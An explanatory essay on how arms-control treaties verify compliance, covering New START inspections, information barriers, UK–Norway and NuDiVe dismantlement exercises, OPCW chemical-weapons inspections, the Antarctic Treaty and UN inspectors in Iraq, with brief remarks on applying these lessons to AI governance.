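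Counting became more exact over time. START I assumed that every missile of a given type carried a full load of warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads under this rule in July 2009, though the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200. New START counted the actual warheads on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

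Checking one missile per visit may seem too little, but the chance of catching a large fraud adds up:

chance of finding at least one overloaded missile = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of missiles with extra warheads, and n is the number of missiles that inspectors pick at random. If a state overloaded a fifth of its missiles, inspectors who picked ten would find at least one overloaded missile 89 per cent of the time. If it overloaded only 2 per cent, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, but the state would also gain far fewer warheads.

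Critics thought New START had given up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists 12 types of inspection and exhibition under START I and argues that the new treaty dropped or weakened most of the older one's checks. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the number of Russian sites had fallen from about 70 to 35, and that one visit to a base could now cover what had once taken two. By those figures, the yearly visits could cover about half of the sites under New START, compared with 40 per cent under START I. The defenders were right about missile bases, but losing the permanent monitors at Votkinsk made it harder to know how many mobile missiles Russia was building.

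New START also left out warheads in storage. Either side could keep thousands of them and later load some onto missiles that had room for more. To verify the number in storage, inspectors would need to count the containers and also know whether each one held a real warhead.

### A machine that answers only yes or no

An information barrier is a device meant to measure a secret object and show the inspector only a yes or no. The main attempt to develop one for an international body was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in September 1996. Both countries wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium left over from their dismantled weapons would never go back into weapons. The IAEA was already checking some surplus American plutonium, but much of the rest was still in secret shapes.

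Ordinary safeguards instruments would have revealed too much about these parts. As the IAEA described the problem, its inspectors had to reach credible conclusions of their own, while both states had to keep weapon designs from them, as Article I of the NPT requires. The three parties therefore worked on equipment that measured neutrons and gamma rays behind an information barrier. A check would go roughly like this:

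1. The parties agree on the questions. For example, does the container hold plutonium, is the plutonium weapons-grade, and is there more than a set minimum?
2. The host puts the closed container into a shielded chamber, which keeps radiation and electronic signals from reaching the inspectors.
3. A gamma-ray detector measures the mix of plutonium types, and a neutron detector measures how much plutonium-240 there is.
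4. A computer inside the barrier works out the total and compares each result with the agreed limits.
5. The inspectors see a green or red light for each question, and the machine erases its measurements.
6. The inspectors seal the container and keep it under surveillance, so that nobody can replace it after the test.

The third and fourth steps depend on a simple calculation:

total plutonium = plutonium-240 ÷ its share of all the plutonium

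If the neutron detector found 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays showed that this was 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total would be 4 kilograms. That number might help someone work out the weapon's design. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspectors would see only a green light.

A green light does not prove that the object came from a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass the test if it were heavy enough. This mattered little for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to keep plutonium out of weapons, since a lump from another source would be just as useful for making one. It would matter much more in a treaty that required states to dismantle a certain number of warheads.

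*Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explained that by 2001 the three parties had developed equipment and methods but had made no legal commitment to use them. They had also drafted a model agreement and discussed who would pay. Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a seminar summary from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. In 2000 the members of the NPT had called on the three parties to finish the project and put it into practice.

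The project ended in 2002 instead. In a later conference abstract, Shea blamed changes of leadership in Washington and Moscow, and wrote that the new governments chose to "call it a success, and walk away". He had an interest in defending his project, and he acknowledged that some issues remained unresolved. Still, scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, which supports his view that the initiative ended more for political than technical reasons. Neither state ever submitted secret weapon parts to the IAEA under the scheme.

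### How can both sides trust the machine?

The hardest problem with an information barrier is that each side has a reason to distrust it. The host fears that a hidden memory or transmitter will pass its secrets to the inspectors, who in turn fear that the host has rigged the machine to show a green light for an empty box. The inspectors cannot check for rigging by looking at the measurements, because the barrier exists to hide them. They also cannot take the machine home afterwards, because it has measured a secret object and the host will not release it.

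One answer is to design the machine together so that both sides know what every part does, as British and Norwegian experts later did for their exercises with a mock weapon. New START used a simpler version of this idea for its neutron detectors. Before a side first used a detector model, it had to give the other side a sample to buy or examine, and the other side then had 30 days to accept or reject it.

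Another answer is for the host to supply several copies of the measuring machine and let the inspectors choose. Suppose it supplies ten. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the secret object and take the other nine apart. The host keeps the machine that made the measurement. If the host has rigged one machine, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of using it. If it has rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one among the nine. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged part, which is difficult with modern computer chips, so some designers prefer simple or old processors.

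Both sides also had to protect the equipment from tampering between visits. New START allowed one to three sets of neutron detectors at each airport where inspectors arrived. The side that had not supplied the detectors could partly dismantle them if it did no damage. The detectors then went into sealed containers in a room that nobody could enter without representatives of both countries. When inspectors arrived, they checked the seals, chose a set and tested it. If the detectors were their own, they also measured a radioactive source of known strength, and the result had to be within 15 per cent of the laboratory value.

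The treaty included similar precautions for the satellite receivers that confirmed a silo's position. The host supplied the receivers and could have altered them to give false positions. The inspectors therefore tested them at two places with known coordinates, one of which they chose themselves, and then sealed them in a case until the inspectors reached the silo.

These methods worked for instruments that measured harmless objects and map positions. An information barrier would have to pass the same tests while measuring a real weapon part, and a hidden flaw could reveal one of the host's design secrets or lead the inspectors to accept a fake. Negotiators avoided that risk when counting covered shapes was enough for their purpose.

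### How the visits ended

The two sides had made 328 New START inspections by March 2020, when they stopped because of Covid. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 but did not restart inspections. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional circumstances. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The negotiators had meant the clause for rare cases, such as a natural disaster or a base involved in a military operation.

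That November, while the Biden administration was still trying to revive the process, *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) discussed how inspections could work during a war. Russia then postponed a meeting on the subject. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States later withheld its own in return. Each side could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

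New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the six months had passed without a dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

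In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reported that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. No treaty now lets American or Russian inspectors count the other side's warheads, and China has never accepted such inspections.

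## Have states without a weapon ever inspected those that hold it?

Inspectors from countries that never had chemical weapons watched the United States and Russia destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of them. Nobody has done the same with nuclear warheads. Norway, Sweden, Germany and other states without nuclear weapons have only rehearsed it, using mock weapons and invented countries. The nearest real case is South Africa. It let the IAEA examine its records and former weapon sites in 1993, but it had already taken apart the six bombs it had built.

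### Why a warhead inspector must not learn too much

The more inspectors see, the more certain they can usually be. But Article I of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make a bomb, and Article II bars those states from seeking or receiving such help. If Britain showed a warhead's design to a Norwegian inspector, both countries would breach the treaty.

The rule is much looser between two nuclear-armed states. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant 2019), a study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes how American specialists took measurements at several stages as Britain dismantled its retired Chevaline warheads. A 1958 defence agreement allows the two countries to share nuclear weapon secrets. Norway has no such agreement with Britain and could not sign one without breaking the NPT.

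In the 1960s, a US project called Cloud Gap tested whether inspectors could confirm that material from a dismantling plant had come from a weapon. The final report concluded that they would almost certainly need to learn something about the weapon's design. Inspectors from excluded states therefore need some of the knowledge that the treaty exists to keep from them. If inspectors of AI systems could copy a model's weights, they would have the restricted technology itself.

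### Torland dismantles a bomb

In 2005 Britain offered to study disarmament inspections with any interested state that had no nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and research under the UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007. The initiative was the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to work together on the subject, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

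Britain and Norway swapped roles for the first exercises, partly to reduce the risk of leaking real secrets. Norwegians played the hosts in Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs. The British played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional state without nuclear weapons. The mock weapons laboratory was in Norway, and the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

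After a first visit in December 2008, the inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow one bomb through its dismantling, which took several days. A few of them saw its outer casing, but otherwise they followed it as a series of closed containers:

1. They checked the empty workshop for hidden radioactive material and put seals on the inside of the building.
2. The hosts brought in the container with the bomb. An information barrier, which shows only a green or red light, confirmed that the declared material was inside.
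3. The hosts took the bomb apart. Cameras watched the ceilings and the exits that nobody was supposed to use.
4. The information barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core. The inspectors checked every other container with ordinary detectors, and it could leave only if it held nothing radioactive.
5. They sealed the core's container, followed it to a monitored store and searched the workshop again.

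Torland supplied all the instruments used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. It also supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glue with glitter in it, which formed a different random pattern on each one. They photographed the patterns and compared the pictures later to check that nobody had replaced a seal. The inspectors had to give up their phones and watches and write in numbered notepads, which the hosts read before the notes left the area.

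The inspectors reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared had gone through the declared process, but they could not prove that what Torland first presented was an Odin bomb. The two governments called this the initialization problem. A state could present a fake containing the right material, let the inspectors follow it into the store, and keep the real bomb. Torland provided serial numbers and an edited history of the weapon, but a cheating state could forge those too.

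The exercise also showed how easily the physical checks could fail. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors could not seal covered tools that the hosts needed for their work, even though a cover might have hidden stolen material. The hosts also made mistakes. At times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

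Even so, both teams said they were highly confident they had met their obligations, which is a reason to treat such statements with caution. The teams had become friendlier as the work went on. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantling, but they could not say what part it might play in proving that the warhead was real.

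### Norwegians at a British weapons site

In December 2010 the Norwegians became the inspectors, and the exercise moved to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads. They visited a building not used in real dismantling. They were only preparing for later inspections, by learning how the building worked and planning where to use seals and detectors. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

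The inspectors left this preparatory stage without a workable inspection plan, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The hosts withheld plans of the building and described it ambiguously, so the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The inspectors could not move around freely enough to find routes someone might use to remove material. They also could not learn how the warhead container was built, so they could not judge whether a seal on it would hold or whether the hosts could fool a detector beside it. Rules on fire and explosives took more of their time than they had expected.

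Plant reports that Norwegian participants saw this exercise as a turning point because it convinced them that the British security worries were genuine. It is less clear how far the result applies to a real inspection. A government that wanted to prove it was disarming would have reasons to help inspectors more than the hosts were told to. But a real weapons laboratory would probably start with similar habits of secrecy, and its safety and security regulators would have to agree to any change.

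One lesson was that hosts should ask why each piece of information is secret. A site may be able to share its guard routines with a treaty partner because it can change them afterwards, but it cannot take back a warhead design. Sorting secrets this way would have given the Norwegians some of what they needed, such as a plan of the building, without bringing them any closer to building a bomb.

The two countries also improved their information barrier. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but its designers still described it as a research tool. It also did not solve the initialization problem.

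### Larger exercises and a failed inspection

The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 the four ran a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) explains that the inspectors tracked warheads from when they left military units until they were delivered for dismantling, and compared them with warheads that stayed in service. A treaty might need such checks fairly early, because states can take warheads out of service long before they agree to destroy them.

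The organisers used real cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb. In *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) judged that the multinational inspection team had succeeded within the exercise, and that states with and without nuclear weapons had both contributed. However, they were describing their own project, and Plant noted that the four governments had not published a detailed report like the one Britain and Norway had produced on their work. The partners also first promised a model inspection protocol, but later promised only "model verification strategies".

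Plant suspected that Britain valued this research mainly for its diplomatic use. He estimated that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on the work, while its nuclear weapons programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over ten years. He doubted that there would be another exercise on the scale of LETTERPRESS. But in 2024 about 40 people from the same four countries took part in one at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, according to Norway's nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024). This time they tested whether continuous monitoring could show that a plant was not secretly making or maintaining weapons.

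France and Germany organised multinational exercises called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. In September 2019, people from 11 countries took part as inspectors, hosts or evaluators. The inspectors checked just before and after an imaginary dismantling whether anyone had diverted the nuclear material. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) concluded that inspections involving states with and without nuclear weapons were possible.

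At the end of the second NuDiVe exercise, in April 2022, the inspectors could not confirm the dismantling. The imaginary host country, Ipindovia, had to reduce its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) announced teams of seven inspectors and seven hosts. The mock warhead held a radioactive source that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium.

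According to the official documentation of NuDiVe 2022, several things went wrong on the fourth day. After the dismantling, the hosts suggested sealing the plutonium container in a different room. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader, although nobody had checked that room for hidden material or ways to remove it. For part of the time, only one inspector watched the unsealed container among several hosts. One of the two cameras in the room froze. The terminal for the electronic seal then failed, and the hosts brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authentic.

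The hosts were sure that nothing had gone missing. The inspectors replied that they could not rule out a loss, since a host had leaned over the open container and nobody had checked the cart beneath it. The evaluators blamed much of the trouble on poor preparation. Covid had kept the teams from meeting beforehand, and several participants were new to the subject.

The failure is weak evidence against using inspectors from excluded states, because better training would have prevented most of the mistakes. It also showed that inspectors could refuse to give a clean result after several days of generally good cooperation, despite the organisers' visible disappointment. In a real inspection, though, confusion caused by both sides might have brought an innocent government under suspicion.

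The 2022 exercise also included an American device that could help with the initialization problem. It records the radiation pattern of one object and later checks whether another object matches, without showing the pattern to the inspectors. If the inspectors were sure that the first object was a real warhead, they could use the device to check others of the same type. They might choose the first warhead at random from missiles in service, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes, but they would then need access to bases as well as to the dismantling plant.

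### Outsiders at chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including those that had large stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs inspectors from dozens of countries, most of which never declared a chemical arsenal. People from states without declared arsenals have therefore inspected states that held large ones, although they did so as staff of an international body and not for their own governments.

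Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000 tonnes, together more than nine-tenths of all that members have declared. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were operating. They checked the shells and containers against the declarations, watched them enter the destruction process, and could have samples analysed to confirm the contents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

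This was possible partly because the weapons' contents did not have to be hidden from the inspectors, who could confirm them directly without an information barrier. The convention itself names the main agents it bans, so a chemist would learn little new from a sample of sarin from an old American shell. The hosts were also giving up their whole stock, so they would keep no arsenal whose weak points an inspector might discover.

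The United States nevertheless set limits on inspections in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, though the convention gives members no such right. Samples taken in the United States may not go abroad for analysis, so the OPCW cannot use foreign laboratories to check an American result. The Senate also required that, if a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government first obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of a probable crime. The OPCW still watched the destruction of the declared stockpile, but these limits could matter a great deal in a dispute about a hidden one.

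The OPCW's success also covered only what governments had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain held Russia responsible, which Russia denied. Inspectors counting shells at Russia's destruction plants could not have found such a programme.

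### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection to look for undeclared weapons, but none ever has. Governments have practised the procedure. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory got its first real experience of arms inspections from one such rehearsal, according to Plant. The OPCW completed a trial in the United States in 2001.

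The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested an inspection. Cuba made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay but did not request one either. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance but did not demand access to any site in Russia.

This is partly because the accuser takes a large risk. It has to name a site and explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies work. The host then has several days to clean up, and if inspectors find nothing, it can present their report as proof of innocence. The accuser may have to pay for the visit if the OPCW's Executive Council decides that it abused the right to request an inspection. It can also expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return.

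Governments have also had less risky options. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to try to settle doubts through consultation before requesting an inspection, but does not require this. When evidence of chemical attacks emerged from the war in Syria, the OPCW and the UN set up special investigations instead.

Some lawyers think this caution has gone too far. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, the previous November and had reported no activity that broke the convention. An inspection might have tested the claim that Syria was still using the centre for chemical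 weapons. However, Syria would have had time to move anything incriminating. The three governments also wanted to deter further attacks, which an inspection alone was unlikely to do.

The unused right may still discourage cheating, since no government can rule out a demand for inspection. But it has not given small states a practical way to inspect large ones. Any member could have demanded a visit to an American or Russian site, but none thought it worth the political damage.

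### Free access in Antarctica

States use their inspection rights more readily in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Each consultative party, meaning a member with a vote, may send observers of its own nationality. Article VII gives these observers complete freedom of access at any time to every station and all its equipment, and to ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The host cannot reject an observer or declare a building off limits.

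There were 12 consultative parties at first, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and 29 by 2025. New Zealand first used the right in 1963, when its observers visited American stations. American observers inspected Soviet and other stations the following year. Since then, small and middle-sized states have often shared the cost of a ship or aircraft. Australia, Peru and Britain carried out a joint inspection in 2005, Germany and South Africa in 2013, and Argentina and Chile in 2017. The United States and Russia inspected other countries' stations together in 2012. Observers have reported no serious breach of the military bans. Much of their work now concerns waste, fuel storage and other environmental matters covered by a 1991 protocol.

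Many of the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties have no nuclear weapons, and they inspect nuclear-armed states on the same terms as everyone else. They are not complete outsiders, because a state that joined later must do substantial research in Antarctica to gain a vote. Few inspect often, since each pays for its own expeditions and some stations are very hard to reach.

Governments can easily accept open access in Antarctica because their stations there contain little that they need to hide. Most are research bases, and the treaty already asks members to share their scientific results. It also sets aside territorial disputes, so admitting foreign observers does not weaken any state's claim. A state would be unlikely to build a secret weapons plant where all fuel has to arrive by ship or air. Governments have not offered observers the same complete freedom of access to their weapons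 laboratories at home.

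## What has inspection given away to spies, competitors and military planners?

Foreign observers can go anywhere in an Antarctic station because it holds little worth stealing. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors searched for banned weapons at sites belonging to the president's security service, and the United States used their work to collect its own intelligence. This is the best-documented case of spying through an inspection body. Elsewhere, there is more evidence that governments and companies feared leaks than that leaks happened, but the fear alone has obstructed agreements.

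### Why more access can make a deal harder

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may show the inspecting state where the host is weak. If the inspecting state learns enough, it may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no level of access avoids both dangers, and that this is the main reason states so rarely limit their weapons.

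They work this out in a model of two states that bargain over a dispute, round after round. The host could secretly arm, and the inspecting state offers it a better settlement if it does not. The host keeps to the deal only if it expects cheating to cost at least as much as it would bring:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, assuming that a newly armed host displays its weapons. S is the most the host can lose if the deal collapses, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of trying to make them, and δ discounts later gains. τ has to be higher if the weapon is quicker to make or more powerful.

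Another condition sets an upper limit on access. Wider access raises τ, but it may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond a certain level of access, that state would rather attack than keep the deal, and the host, expecting this, refuses to admit inspectors. If access gave the inspecting state no military advantage, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could let inspectors see everything. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

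Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets. Let x be the amount of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything). Suppose the chance of detecting cheating is √x and the leakage of military secrets, on the same scale, is x. The inspecting state insists on a detection chance of at least 0.6, so x must be at least 0.36. The host accepts leakage of no more than 0.3, so x cannot exceed 0.3 and the two sides cannot agree. Now suppose they cut leakage to x/2, perhaps by covering equipment, as Brazil did at Resende. The host can then accept any x up to 0.6, so any level of access from 0.36 to 0.6 suits both.

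The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and hosts than for others. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without entering many other places. A state could quickly turn that material into a bomb at any of many military bases, and inspectors would have to visit them all to check. A host also has more to lose if its army runs the sites, or if it keeps secret what a free press would already have reported elsewhere.

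### How much of the history does this explain?

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it once inspectors had seen the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

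Coe and Vaynman find that the worry about inspections exposing secrets persisted throughout the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded a few years later, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. In the INF Treaty talks, the Reagan administration first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides settled on narrower checks, such as the American post at the Votkinsk factory gate. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy hid incompetence more than it protected military strength.

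These documents are good evidence that officials weighed leaks against detection, but weaker evidence of how often leaks decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming better-protected inspections would have prevented. The Soviet change of mind shows that the trade-off depends partly on leaders' possibly mistaken beliefs about their own secrets.

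Other scholars have put more weight on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must be open to a deal before the espionage problem is worth solving. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes a deal that would leave both sides better off, so it is of little use where one side expects to win the race. Earlier writers blamed domestic opponents of arms control, but Coe and Vaynman answer that such opponents are influential only because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. Vaynman's later book does add a political cause. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

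*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the trade-off between transparency and security to AI and expects arms control for AI in general to fail. For superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it argues that an imperfect balance between the two could be enough. It also argues more broadly that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a smaller prize for cheating does reduce the detection a deal needs, but both governments would have to believe that the prize is small.

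Coe and Vaynman suggest several solutions, including having a third party inspect the host and tell the other side only whether the host has complied. They add that this works only if both sides trust the third party not to leak what it learns and to keep spies off its staff. The UN tried a similar arrangement in Iraq.

### American spies and UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM could go anywhere at any time, but it began without a regular budget. Governments lent it nearly all its staff and paid their salaries, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Governments also supplied equipment and transport. Most of the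 inspectors came from the United States, Russia and Western Europe, where people knew how such weapons worked.

UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and found evidence of a biological programme that Iraq had denied. In the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to a campaign of concealment, and the inspectors began to study how it worked. This led them to the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him at the time, so details of his security arrangements were very useful to it.

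In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's investigation to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington confirmed installing equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Washington also confirmed that it gave the parts about banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material for itself. Officials blamed Iraq for having the same organisations guard both the weapons and the regime.

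A more serious charge followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment. UNSCOM had set up a system in 1996 to send pictures from its cameras to Baghdad. The antennas allegedly picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. The Post cited unnamed American officials, and the White House and State Department would not comment directly on its report.

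CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an inspector, claimed that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof of everything he said. A White House spokesman denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change the regime.

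Even the confirmed facts are damaging: UN inspectors in Iraq needed American listening equipment, and the United States kept the intercepted material that the inspectors had no use for. Iraq had complained of spying for years and had for a time banned American inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked visits to protect Saddam, not to hide weapons, which it no longer had by the late 1990s. They cite recordings of his meetings that American forces later captured, and note that nearly all the blocked visits involved the security service, the presidential palaces or similar sites. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

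Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in concluding that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened everything and the 2003 war would not have happened. UNMOVIC's review describes how Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons and documents about them, which made a full account impossible. Wider access could have shown that Iraq was making nothing new, but it could not have restored the missing evidence about the old stocks.

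### What changed when the UN hired its own inspectors

After the scandal, a panel that met in early 1999 advised the UN to employ its own inspectors wherever possible. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

| | UNSCOM (1991–1999) | UNMOVIC (from 1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly the inspectors' own governments | The UN, on fixed-term or short contracts |
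| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then Iraqi oil sales from 1996 | Iraqi oil sales |
| Choice of staff | Expertise first | More weight on a wide spread of countries |

The reform gave governments less control over the inspectors. Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, quotes a minister saying that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain which Britons it hired. UNMOVIC also kept a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries and called them up when needed. This resembles a rotating national team, except that the UN employed the specialists while they served. UNMOVIC's review claims that this mixture made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda.

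UNMOVIC's inspectors were less experienced as a result. It kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* reported in November 2002 that three-quarters of its roughly 270 inspectors had never worked in Iraq. Tim McCarthy, who had taken part in 15 UNSCOM inspections, said he had needed five or six visits before he began to grasp the weapons programmes. *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the war, describes a loss of expertise because of short contracts. Most visits in the first six weeks served to familiarise inspectors with the sites and methods. Those six weeks were more than a third of the inspectors' time in Iraq, because they left in March 2003, less than four months after they had started.

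UNSCOM had also lost knowledge, because governments could not always send the same person back and newcomers spent much of their time learning about the site. Few countries had people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, so an inspectorate that avoids those countries may end up with inspectors who do not recognise what they are looking at.

Some American officials thought UNMOVIC gave up too much effectiveness for wider acceptance. The US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a set of released briefing slides, predicted that having fewer Americans, Britons and other Europeans would make the new body more acceptable to other countries but less effective. The slides also warned that the United States might share less secret intelligence with it. The Wisconsin Project's *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* similarly complained that UN employees could not use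 intelligence well. The critics had a point about experience, but they wrongly expected a weak inspectorate to miss weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

It is harder to tell whether the reform kept spies out. A UN contract does not stop an inspector from reporting to a former employer, and UNMOVIC worked in Iraq too briefly for its record to prove much. A contract also does not change how inspectors think. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, recalled that French and Russian colleagues tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were more sceptical. Mixing nationalities balances these tendencies better than changing who pays the inspectors.

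### Iran turns away named inspectors

A state can refuse an inspector whom the IAEA proposes, and Iran may also withdraw its consent later. In September 2023 it withdrew consent for several inspectors at once. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including enrichment experts. He acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed this. Iran gave its reason as political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, not spying by the inspectors.

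A host's right to reject inspectors protects it from spies, but also lets it remove the inspectors most likely to notice something wrong. The host does not have to prove anything, and the agency cannot easily replace someone who has spent years learning about a country's plants.

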